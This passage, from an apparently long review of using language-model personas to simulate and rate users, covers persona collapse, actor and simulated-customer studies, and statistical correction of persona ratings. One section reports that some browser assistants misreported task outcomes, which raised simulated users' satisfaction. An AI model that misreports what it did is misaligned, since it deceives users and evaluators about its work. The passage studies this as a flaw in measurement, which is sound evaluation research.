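| CoSER-Llama-8B | 16% | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 6% | 22.3 | 1.1 |

Qwen3-4B's personas resembled many real people but varied in only about half as many ways as those people did. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, chose the middle answer 84% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers varied widely, but few resembled real people's, so variety alone isn't a good sign either.

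The last column gives the gap, in standard deviations, between the average answers of personas described as high in a trait, such as extraversion, and those described as low. The models that followed the descriptions most closely all had gaps above 7. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists consider a gap of 2 huge. That standard comes from comparing groups such as men and women, and people sorted by the trait itself would differ more. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of the population are about 4 standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each third. Even compared with that, the models with gaps above 7 exaggerated the difference by a factor of two or three.

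A developer who checks only whether extraverted personas give extraverted answers would therefore favour the models that exaggerate most. Demographic profiles can similarly overstate differences between groups, but these persona descriptions state the trait outright.

When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage grew slowly and stayed far below that of a sample of real people. They conclude that collections on the scale of PersonaHub or *MatrAIx* won't close the gap. That seems right if one model plays all the personas, but they didn't try a mixture of models.

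Collapse also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the least varied answers to the personality questions but the widest range of answers to the moral ones. A developer therefore can't assume that personas that vary enough on one task will vary enough on another. The study included no frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show how severe collapse is in the strongest models.

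### Longer descriptions

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that as persona descriptions became more detailed, the models' internal representations of different personas moved closer together and their answers became more alike. The personas also failed to reproduce disagreements between real groups of people about politics, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. Personas with only an age and a gender predicted people's behaviour better than detailed customer profiles from marketing.

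Some combinations of details, such as education with gender, kept the personas distinct. With one model, the average distance between personas reached 15.78 for the most stable combinations and 5.88 for those prone to collapse. But combinations that worked for one task often didn't work for another.

*DeepPersona* (2025) reports a contrasting result, using software that writes much more detailed personas than usual. When these personas stood in for the citizens of real countries, their personality scores were 17% closer to the real data than those of simpler simulated citizens. Both results can be true, because a population's average can become more accurate while its members become more alike.

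The source of a persona's details may matter more than their number. Venkit and colleagues found that personas built from people's own questionnaire answers did better than Nemotron personas on a large test of social and behavioural questions. Adding the same kinds of information to Nemotron personas improved them, but longer or more fluent summaries written by a model were no substitute for that information.

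### Which population the personas stand for

A population of personas can only represent a particular group of people, and many researchers don't specify one. Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 studies and found that 43% targeted an undefined general population, while only 8% targeted an occupation and 5% targeted patients or other healthcare groups. Most didn't discuss whether their personas were representative, and 60% used artificial settings unlikely to resemble how people use language models. A third reused an existing persona dataset unchanged, so flaws in a popular dataset can spread to many studies.

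The review covers leading conferences up to April 2025 and only papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, so practice may have improved since. Batzner and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for researchers, with six parts:

| Part | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Application | The task and the setting in which it arises |
| Population | Whom the personas represent and which attributes they include |
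| Data source | Where the personas come from and how the researchers made them |
| Ecological validity | Whether the personas match the population and the interactions resemble real use |
| Reproducibility | The code, the full set of personas and adequate documentation |
| Generalisability and transparency | Limitations, ethics, funding and the researchers' own backgrounds |

PERSONA would do fairly well on this checklist. Castricato and colleagues name their population, compare its demographics with the census, publish the dataset and acknowledge that it covers only the United States. But the checklist doesn't cover whether the personas make the same choices as real people who fit the descriptions, or whether they differ from one another as much as those people do. Researchers could answer both questions by collecting first-person ratings from even a modest sample of those people. They could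 also use these ratings to correct the synthetic labels statistically.

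## Raters who play the user through a whole conversation

A persona can only affect the rating when the rater reads a finished answer, but it also affects the assistant's answers when the rater holds the conversation as that user before rating it, because the assistant responds to what the rater asks, reveals and tolerates.

Suppose the shop assistant whose spreadsheet turns 00417 into 417 writes to a chatbot, "excel keeps messing up my numbers". The chatbot replies with advice about decimal places, which the shop assistant tries for ten minutes before giving up. A player whose persona card mentions part numbers, missing zeros and tomorrow's supplier file might put all three in the first message, get the right fix and give top marks. The player may know exactly how a shop assistant would react to that conversation, but the real shop assistant would not have had that conversation.

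It helps to separate these two sources of error. Write r for a rating, with P for the player and U for the user, so that r_P(U) is the player's rating of the user's conversation. Then

r_P(P) − r_U(U) = [r_P(P) − r_P(U)] + [r_P(U) − r_U(U)]

The first bracket is the effect of having a different conversation, and the second is the effect of rating the same conversation differently. If the user rates their own conversation 2 out of 5, and the player would rate that conversation 3 but rates their own 5, then two points of the three-point gap come from the conversation and one comes from the rating. The errors can also cancel out, so a player who is less patient than the user but rates more generously could match the user's score by luck.

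### Patient actors

Medical schools examine students with actors who play patients. Google has adapted this exam to test AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), actors played patients in 149 scenarios. For each scenario, they chatted by text with both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actors rated AMIE higher on 24 of 26 qualities. Specialist doctors also assessed the consultations, and rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32.

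An actor who volunteers too much information does so with both AMIE and the doctor, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The comparison could still be skewed, because a forthcoming patient most helps whichever side is worse at drawing people out, and the doctors weren't used to consulting by text chat.

The actors also follow scripts that settle some of the choices a real patient would make. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the researchers told actors to upload images such as skin photos and lab results. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), they made sure every scenario included things the assistant might be able to see or hear. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) also used actors with purpose-built scenarios. A patient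 at home might not think to photograph a rash, or might be too embarrassed to, so the actors' ratings describe consultations in which the patient has already done something useful.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. They reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes to AI improved.

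This is encouraging for AMIE, but it doesn't show that the actors had rated the way patients would. The study had no actors and no comparison group of patients who chatted with a doctor instead of AMIE. It used a newer version of AMIE and excluded people with mental health complaints and people whose only device for chatting was a phone. A doctor watched every chat and then talked to the patient, clarifying information and correcting any errors by AMIE. The patients filled in the satisfaction survey only after this conversation, so their ratings may partly reflect the doctor's help.

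Brodeur and colleagues list several things that actors may not capture, including anxiety, unpredictable symptoms and differences in how well people understand health information. A direct test would be to give actors the facts of real patients' cases and have them consult the same version of AMIE. Actors could also rate the patients' own transcripts, which would isolate the second bracket.

### Annotators who write their own personas

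Komoravolu and Mrini (2025), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, let human players choose whom to play. They had ten professional annotators test two chatbots, one that plans trips and one that writes Wikipedia-style articles. For each chatbot, an annotator went through these steps with three personas:

1. Define the persona's attitude and goal. For the travel planner, personas could differ in budget, dietary needs or preferred flight times.
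2. Chat with the assistant as that persona and try to reach the goal.
3. Rate the conversation and write notes on what went well or badly.

Annotators who write their own personas can avoid the problem in the EMPA pilot, where people had to play an elite climber or someone with a rare disease. But they will probably leave out the users they find hardest to imagine.

In the third step, the annotators also rated partly as quality inspectors rather than as the users they were playing. One criterion was whether the article's sources met Wikipedia's standards, which a persona who wants a quick draft may not care about.

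Komoravolu and Mrini compared the annotators with their own software, which also invents personas, plays them and rates the conversations. These are the average ratings:

| Chatbot | Criterion | Annotators | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | Handling of constraints | 4.07 | 3.53 |
| Travel planner | Communication | 3.63 | 4.11 |
| Travel planner | Overall usefulness | 3.78 | 3.36 |
| Article writer | Citations | 3.53 | 3.60 |
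| Article writer | Completeness | 3.70 | 4.00 |
| Article writer | Style and organisation | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Article writer | Overall usefulness | 3.60 | 3.80 |

The human raters and the software each rated their own conversations, so the differences in ratings reflect both the conversations and how they were judged. The software targets suspected weaknesses and makes the next test harder after a good score. It probably had the harder conversations, yet it gave higher ratings on five of the seven criteria, which suggests that it was the more lenient judge. The lower rating it gave for handling constraints could simply mean that it set harder constraints.

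The notes show a clearer difference. Five of the ten annotators criticised the travel planner's tone and three criticised the article writer's, while the software reported no problems with tone. But the software finished in 20 to 30 minutes and the annotators' round took ten days, which helps explain why developers want models to play the users.

### A model that plays the user and then rates

Researchers used human actors as the standard for early model players. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) compared a simulated patient with people acting as patients and found that the simulation's scores were even more consistent than the actors'. This consistency helps when comparing medical chatbots, but real patients may be less consistent than either the simulation or the actors.

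*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI assistants that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as finding information or booking a stay. The model GPT-5.6-terra played 44 personas in four groups: experts, older people, young adults and practical users with a deadline. For each of 74 tasks, it received a profile and the original instruction, which described everything that would satisfy the user. It wrote a request in the persona's words, answered the assistant's questions and then rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5. The assistants saw only the conversation.

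Average task completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the personas' requests. Satisfaction fell from 4.04 to 3.59 for experts and to 3.10 for older users. The simulated older users also told the assistants less. Requirements that the user never mentioned were the main cause of 23% of the failures for older users, compared with 6% for experts. Older users' low satisfaction therefore partly depends on the model's estimate of how much a retired person would leave out, so it doesn't establish that older people are harder to please.

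The model also only partly expressed the profiles. Another instance of the model judged that the user's messages clearly reflected, on average, 15% of the profile's main aspects. Some messages contradicted the profile, most often when an expert who was supposed to want every detail asked for a brief answer.

### Agreement with two annotators

Two people rated 990 of the outcomes on the same five-point scale. They could use the conversation, the assistant's final answer, the titles and addresses of the open pages and the user's profile. On tasks that change a website, such as placing an order, they and the persona agent rated again after seeing what had changed. Li and colleagues also had a separate instance of GPT-5.6-terra judge how well the assistant had served the user. The table shows how often each model's ratings matched the annotators':

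| Model's rating | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona agent, on delivery | 37% and 38% | 78% and 80% | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Persona agent, after checking the site | 32% and 36% | 65% | 0.30 and 0.33 |
| Outside judge, on delivery | 49% and 58% | – | 0.52 and 0.60 |

High agreement within one point is easy to reach on a five-point scale. Of the 25 possible pairs of ratings, 5 match exactly and 8 differ by one point, so two people who rated at random would be within one point of each other 13/25 = 52% of the time. Real ratings tend to cluster, which would raise that figure. The weighted kappas of about 0.4 are a better measure, and they show only modest agreement.

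The annotators also didn't see the original instruction, which the persona agent had, so only the agent could mark an assistant down for missing something the user had never mentioned. Neither annotator was the user, so their ratings were proxy ratings too.

Although the outside judge agreed more closely with the annotators, Li and colleagues prefer the persona agent's rating. They argue that it reflects everything the user needed and better separates successful tasks from failed ones. They measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On tasks that change a website, the outside judge scored 0.56, while the persona agent scored 0.62 on delivery and 0.76 after checking the site. On information tasks, the persona agent's ratings correlated with task completion at 0.59, and the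 outside judge's at 0.33.

This argument is partly circular, because the original instruction defines both success and the persona agent's goal. One older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the assistant sent an offer to a freelancer. The assistant stopped to ask, and the user rated it 5 out of 5, but the task counted as a failure because the instruction was to send the offer.

Correct stops like this made up 138 of the 343 cases where a persona's request did worse than the original instruction on these tasks. On delivery, the persona agent judged the task done in 62% of these stops. After seeing that nothing on the site had changed, it judged the task done in only 7%, and its average satisfaction fell from 3.69 to 1.86. The 0.76 therefore comes partly from penalising assistants for doing what the user asked. Li and colleagues recognise this and use the delivery rating to measure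 whether the user was well served.

The delivery rating has a different weakness, because the user relies on the assistant's own account of the outcome. Among the other failures, average satisfaction was 3.47 when the assistant misreported the outcome and 3.13 when its report was accurate. A real user might be fooled in the same way, so the rating could predict the user's satisfaction well but still be a poor measure of whether the assistant had helped.

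### Simulated customers compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested model players against people on a larger scale. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a model normally plays the customer. In their study, 451 people took over that role for 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 simulators dealt with the same assistant. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in several ways:

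| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to supply more details up front and complain less. With most general-purpose models playing the customer, the assistant appeared to perform better than it did with people. It succeeded with 63.6% of human customers' requests, but up to 77.8% of simulated ones. These differences affect the first bracket. A customer who has already supplied the order number, email address and date won't find out how annoying it is to be asked for them one at a time.

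To measure the second bracket, the researchers had models rate the same conversations that people had rated. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall quality higher by 18%. It also gave higher ratings for whether a customer would use the assistant again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the task was complete. If the model overrated every quality by the same amount, a developer could still use it to rank assistants. Because the gap varied so much between qualities, an assistant that merely sounds friendly could gain an unfair advantage.

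The same study gives another reason to doubt that a satisfaction rating is valid just because it separates successful conversations from failed ones. τ-bench's automatic check looks for an exact final state in a database. Of the conversations that failed this check, people considered 71% successful, and they gave almost the same quality ratings to conversations that passed and those that failed. The check has known errors, so people may still care about success. But a simulator could predict the check's results well and still be a poor guide to people's satisfaction.

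The people in this study were also role-playing. They followed instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and had no real seat or refund to lose. The study therefore compares human role-play with model role-play, and customers with their own money at stake might be less patient than either.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to people who speak different kinds of English. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria completed 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. Among the Americans, the assistant succeeded 51% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across difficulty levels, its success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with the White speakers by an average of 12 percentage points,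 and from its rate with the Black speakers by an average of 20.

Compared with American participants, the simulated customers made some tasks look harder and others easier. On tasks where the assistant had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 31% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with them. Some of this gap would appear even if the simulation were perfect, because the researchers chose the tasks by their results in five simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of failing all five runs and looking impossible. The difference between the dialects is harder to explain this way, since both groups drew from the same tasks.

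Seshadri and colleagues measured success rather than satisfaction, but their result matters for ratings because a player who writes standard English may never encounter the misunderstandings that would lead an actual speaker of another dialect to rate the assistant lower. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in 100,000 pairs of real and simulated chats. Models best simulated people whose writing already resembled their own.

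### Whether assistants are the wrong models to play users

These results may show only that assistant-trained models are bad at playing users. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that much of the reported failure comes from telling these models to role-play users, since their training suppresses the ambiguity and variety of real users' behaviour. Kang recommends base models instead, and gives each one a life story written by a base model. In Kang's experiments, base models were better than assistant-trained models at predicting what people would say, and their language was more varied.

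That makes base models promising for playing the user, but in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* they matched people's ratings less well than instruction-tuned models did. Kang also proposes having a base model write the user's messages while an instruction-tuned model supervises it.

Training a model to behave like a user hasn't reliably solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models trained for role-play or user simulation scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results to the models' limited ability to follow complex role-play instructions. All four are small, so a larger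 model trained this way might do better.

A version of HumanLM, which had done well in its developers' own test, scored lowest. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained it to work out a person's stance, emotions and goals before writing a reply. They had 111 participants reply to a Reddit post and then compare their own reply with simulated ones. Of these, 56% found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45% for the best alternative. This is a good test because the participants themselves judged the match. But giving an opinion about a stranger's family quarrel is quite different from asking to exchange a pair of shoes. On conversations with AI assistants, HumanLM improved on the best alternative by only 4%, compared with an average of 16% across six kinds of text.

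### Players based on real conversations

A model may play a user better if its instructions come from real users' behaviour. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o analyse 7,275 people's chats and write commands for imitating each person, such as writing "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating. The commands came with examples where possible, to show the model how strongly to apply them. Without examples, a general instruction to be an angry customer can produce a caricature, with stage directions such as "sniffling".

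With these profiles, a model judge found that the simulated user matched the real one in 45% of comparisons, up from 24%. Writing style matched in only 26%, up from 6%, because GPT-4o struggled to write messily even when told to. When the researchers gave the profiles to simulated customers on τ-bench, the assistant's success rate fell by about three percentage points on average, though it rose in 3 of 12 combinations of simulator and domain.

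*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses software that repeatedly rewrites persona instructions to make simulated conversations resemble real ones. Successful instructions describe concrete habits, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. In a blind test, annotators thought these simulated customers were human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the human customers and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

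The researchers then trained one version of an assistant on conversations with the standard simulator and another on a mixture that included the new personas. They tested both in 239 chats with 36 people. The second version completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the first, and took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6%. Participants also rated it slightly better for task completion and ease. With about 120 chats per version, the overall difference in completed tasks could be due to chance, but the advantage was clearer when the researchers compared results within each task.

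A more realistic player might still rate badly, and neither of these studies compared the improved simulators' ratings with those of real users. Of the eight proprietary models in Zhou and colleagues' main results, Claude 3 Haiku behaved least like people, but its ratings came closest to theirs. Developers could therefore choose the player and the rater separately, and test the rater on conversations that real users have held and rated.

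## Correcting role-played ratings with data from real users

Developers can use real users' ratings both to test a role-playing judge and to improve its estimates. A developer who needs a label for each user, for example to train an assistant that adapts to people, can show the judge how that user rated earlier answers, so that it relies on evidence instead of a description. If the developer only wants to know how satisfied users are on average, they can keep the persona ratings, treat them as a noisy measurement, and correct their average using a sample of real ratings.

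### Past ratings in place of a description

For *PERSONAJUDGE*, researchers at Amazon had 32 professional annotators compare pairs of assistant answers. The annotators chose the more helpful answer in one task and the more harmless answer in the other, or they could answer "neutral". In each task, 21 annotators made 100 judgments each, for a total of 4,200 across both tasks.

Software logged the annotators' clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation and compared the answers. The researchers then showed four language models one, two, four or eight of an annotator's past judgments, with or without the logs and spoken reasons. The models had to predict the same annotator's verdicts on 60 other pairs. This is how often they were right, averaged over the models and the number of examples:

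| What the judge saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No past judgments | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past judgments, logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Spoken reasons improved accuracy the most, and adding logs lowered it whether or not spoken reasons were included. The researchers suggest that a list of clicks contains little information about why someone preferred an answer, and that summaries such as total reading time might work better.

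The best result was a gain of 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness, from 48.2% to 58.1%, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw eight past judgments with reasons. The same setup gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. But the researchers tried 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, so luck probably inflated the best result. The average gains were 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. After a correction for the number of comparisons, three of the 64 gains on harmlessness were statistically significant, and none on helpfulness.

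### Knowing the person or knowing their habits

The researchers also checked whether it mattered whose judgments the models saw. Models were more accurate when shown the annotator's own judgments than when shown another annotator's, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness. On harmlessness, there was no advantage with one example, but it grew to about four points with eight. On helpfulness, it was already about four points with one example.

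The examples may have helped mostly by showing how often an annotator answers "neutral". Annotators gave that answer in 44% of their harmlessness judgments, while judges without examples gave it in 1% to 2%. For one annotator, judges without examples were right 5% to 18% of the time, which suggests that this person answered "neutral" to almost everything. Adding examples of the annotator's past judgments raised accuracy to between 40% and 63%, but always predicting "neutral" would probably have been more accurate.

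A fairer baseline is therefore to always predict each annotator's most frequent answer. On average, judges given past judgments did two points worse than this baseline on harmlessness and four points better on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant. The best setup would beat the baseline by eight or nine points, although the researchers don't report testing this.

The hardest cases were those where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who rated the same pair. The judges gave the annotator's answer in 36% to 37% of these cases. The researchers point out that always predicting the majority answer would score zero here, but random guessing would score 33%. When the judges departed from the majority in these cases, they chose the annotator's answer 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is stronger evidence that they had learned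 something about individuals, though not much.

The annotators judged other people's conversations, so the results show how well a model can imitate a particular annotator. To predict how users would rate their own conversations, a developer would need past ratings from those users. The annotators also didn't repeat any judgments, so it isn't clear how far 58% is from the best possible accuracy.

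### Turning past ratings into a description

A list of past ratings is hard for people to interpret. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had language models summarise each person's ratings as a short description of the values that might explain them. These value profiles are a kind of grounded persona. They then trained a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict ratings from the profiles, and tested it on people whose ratings were not in its training data.

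To compare profiles with other kinds of information, they used the model's loss. If the model gave probability p to the rating that the person actually chose, its loss is −ln p. The information in a description is how much it lowers the average loss:

information = loss without the description − loss with it

Suppose a model with no information about a person assigns a probability of 50% to every correct rating, for a loss (negative natural log of the probability) of 0.69. With the person's past ratings, the probability rises to 60% and the loss falls to 0.51. With a profile instead, the probability is 57% and the loss is 0.56. The past ratings reduce the loss by 0.18 and the profile reduces it by 0.13, so by this measure the profile keeps about 72% of the information in the past ratings.

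Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% on all four of the study's large datasets. As the example shows, this doesn't mean that the predictions were right 70% of the time. In one dataset, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater. The other three contain people's answers to political survey questions and their ratings of hate speech and of chatbot safety.

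Profiles contained more information than demographics in four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. The exception was the political survey, where party and ideology were highly informative. In the other four, demographics generally added little, as Hu and Collier had found.

Only one of the datasets, PRISM, contains people's preferences between an assistant's answers. It provided just 8,000 ratings from about 1,400 people, and the results were too noisy to show much. The evidence for value profiles is therefore weakest for ratings of assistant answers, which are the most relevant ones here.

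It is also unclear how well profiles work with models that haven't been trained to use them. Ryan and colleagues found that a persona written from a user's past choices did not help Llama 3.3 70B, which they had not trained to use such personas. Sorensen and colleagues found that models trained on the dataset in question predicted ratings better than models that only received a prompt. Training may explain the different results, though the tasks also differed.

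### A few groups instead of many individuals

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by which of a few profiles best predicted their past ratings. Two groups kept 60% of the information for chatbot safety and 51% for political opinions. With eight groups, predictions were about as good as with a separate profile for each person.

The two groups for chatbot safety differed mainly in their sensitivity to offensive language. When the researchers used four groups, each had a similar mix of demographics, so a developer could not have found them by sorting people by age or race. Grouping people worked less well for hate speech, where they seem to disagree in more ways.

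A developer might therefore need only a few ratings from a new user to assign them to a useful group. The developer would also avoid storing a detailed guess about each person's values, which some users would find intrusive.

One advantage of profiles is that users can read and correct them. Given two profiles and the predictions based on each, Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time. The predictions therefore reflect the content of the profiles, but the profiles may be wrong because several different values could explain the same ratings. The researchers have not yet asked people whether the profiles describe them well.

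### Models trained on individual annotators

Another option is to train a model on many people's ratings and tell it who gave each one. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama 3 8B, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 US annotators. They had rated the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment of short texts, or the safety of chatbot conversations.

One version of the model saw only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary number that identified the annotator, or both. The results depended on whether the test included new people:

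| Information added to the text | New texts, familiar annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Some improvement | Negligible improvement |
| Identifying number | Much larger improvement | Negligible improvement |
| Both | About the same as the number alone | Negligible improvement |

A number such as 72 doesn't describe the annotator, so the model must have learned how annotator 72 rates from that person's earlier ratings. It had no such ratings for new annotators. Demographics should have helped with new annotators if the model had learned how different groups rate texts.

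Orlikowski and colleagues separated annotators with a unique combination of demographics from those with a common one. Demographics helped mainly when the combination was unique, and gave no consistent benefit when it was common. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number would.

If a developer trains a judge on some of each user's ratings and tests it on the rest, the judge may do well only because it has learned those users' individual preferences. It may not predict the ratings of other people who fit the same persona. The test should include people whose ratings the developer did not use in training.

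Annotators' identifying numbers also helped the model predict the spread of ratings on texts that annotators disagreed about, which could reduce flattening. But each new user would have to supply ratings before the model could learn anything about them. Annotators in this study averaged 40 to 50 ratings each on four of the tasks and about 350 on chatbot safety, with some held back for testing. The models in *PERSONAJUDGE* and the value-profile study need no retraining for a new user, because the prompt includes that person's ratings or profile.

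### Correcting the average

An average rating can be right even if many of the individual ratings are wrong. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore keep the persona ratings but correct their average with real ones. Their method also allows for a sample of raters who differ from the users, rate different kinds of answers, or sometimes give up before finishing. It works as follows:

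1. A model judge gives persona ratings both to the answers that people in the sample saw and to the answers that the target users receive.
2. A statistical model learns to predict people's ratings from the persona rating, the rater's recorded traits and the content.
3. The developer averages its predictions for the target users.
4. For each real rating in the sample, the developer subtracts the prediction from it to find the error.
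5. The developer gives more weight to errors from kinds of raters and content that are underrepresented in the sample, or that often lack a finished rating. The weighted average error is then added to the average from step 3.

In symbols, the corrected average is

θ̂ = (1/N_t) Σᵢ μ̂(Wᵢ, Ŷᵢ) + (1/N_s) Σⱼ α̂ⱼ [Yⱼ − μ̂(Wⱼ, Ŷⱼ)]

Here W is the rater's traits and the content, Ŷ is the persona rating, μ̂ is the predicted human rating, Y is the real rating, and α̂ is the weight. The first sum covers the N_t target cases, and the second covers the N_s in the sample. Unfinished ratings have a weight of zero.

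Suppose 75% of an assistant's users are beginners, but only half of the people in the sample are. Each beginner in the sample gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, and each experienced user gets 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The average predicted rating for the target users is 70 out of 100, and four people have supplied real ratings:

| Rater | Real rating minus prediction | Weight | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
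| Beginner | −6 | 1.5 | −9 |
| Experienced | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Experienced | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Beginner | −4 | 1.5 | −6 |

The weighted errors add up to −15.5, so their average is about −3.9, and the corrected average is 70 − 3.9 = 66.1. Without the weights, the corrected average would be about 67.3, which is too high because the predictions overestimate beginners' satisfaction the most and the sample contains too few beginners. A real study would need far more than four ratings.

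### Why the method is called doubly robust

The corrected average is reliable if either the predictions or the weights are right. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of rater and answer, the errors average out to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the weighted errors measure how far off the predictions are for the target users.

If both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias is the average of

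(error in the weight) × (error in the prediction)

For example, suppose all the predictions are five points too high and all the weights are 10% too large. The correction subtracts 5.5 points instead of five, so the result is only half a point too low. The method offers much less protection if both the predictions and the weights are badly wrong.

### How well the correction worked

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on conversations from PRISM, rated for helpfulness from 1 to 100, and from DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety from 1 to 4. They deliberately used samples that differed from the target users and conversations. They then checked how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average. A sound method's interval should contain it in about 95% of trials.

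| Method | PRISM: error | PRISM: contained true average | DICES: error | DICES: contained true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of persona ratings | 10.0 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Average of ratings in the sample | 1.3 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| PPI++ | 1.0 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI | 0.6 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 0.5 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

PPI++ and RePPI also use real ratings to correct a model's ratings, but they assume that the people who gave the real ratings resemble the target users. The doubly robust method had the smallest errors and the most reliable intervals, though on DICES its intervals still contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Its intervals were somewhat wider than RePPI's.

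The method of estimating the weights made a large difference. The results in the table come from estimating each weight directly. The usual approach is to estimate how common each kind of case is among the target users and how likely a rater is to finish, then combine the two estimates. Small errors in either can produce very large weights. With this approach, the intervals contained the true average in 82% of trials on PRISM and 32% on DICES.

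For these tests, the researchers created the persona ratings by adding errors to the reference ratings, including a shift of a tenth of the scale. The tests therefore show that the method can remove a known bias, but the ten-point error in the persona ratings is not evidence about real personas. In a separate test on DICES, the researchers used persona ratings from real language models, and the method's intervals again contained the true average more often than RePPI's.

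The "human" ratings in the PRISM test also came from a model. GPT-5 played users of a given gender, race, age and education, and the researchers treated its ratings as the truth. The recorded traits of real people can miss something important about them, but that could not happen here because GPT-5 was given no other information about the users. DICES is the better test because its reference ratings came from people, but the persona ratings in its main results were still artificial.

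### When the recorded traits are not enough

The method assumes that people in the sample and target users with the same recorded traits would, on average, give the same answer the same rating. The corrected average can be accurate even if demographics explain only 1% of the variation in individual ratings, as long as the two groups don't differ in other ways that affect their ratings.

Paid raters and users often judge answers differently even when they match in age and education. Raters may read every word of a long answer, while users may be in a hurry and dislike its length. Weighting by age and education can't correct this. The developer would have to record how rushed people were, or collect ratings from users while they are using the assistant.

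The sample also needs to include every kind of target user. If nobody over 70 has rated an answer, there are no errors from that group to weight. If only one or two have, their weights will be very large and the confidence interval very wide.

### How many real ratings each approach needs

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, a judgment took just under a minute, and explaining it took about five minutes more. Eight judgments with reasons would take each person about 45 to 50 minutes. However, the researchers drew their examples from 40 judgments per person, partly to get a balance of different answers, and those 40 took roughly four hours. Logging clicks took no extra time, but the logs usually made predictions worse.

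If 1,000 users each made eight judgments, the 8,000 judgments would take them about 740 to 810 hours in total. The same ratings could help set certainty thresholds for a model judge, but this is still a lot to ask of users.

An average needs far fewer. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and the developer wants a 95% interval of plus or minus two points. With a representative sample and no persona ratings, this takes about

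(1.96 × 25 / 2)² ≈ 600 real ratings

Persona ratings reduce the number of real ratings the developer needs if the two correlate. With a correlation of ρ and plenty of persona ratings, the developer needs about 600 × (1 − ρ²) real ratings instead of 600. On DICES, GPT-5's persona ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with people's, which would reduce the number by less than a fifth, to about 490. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to about 115.

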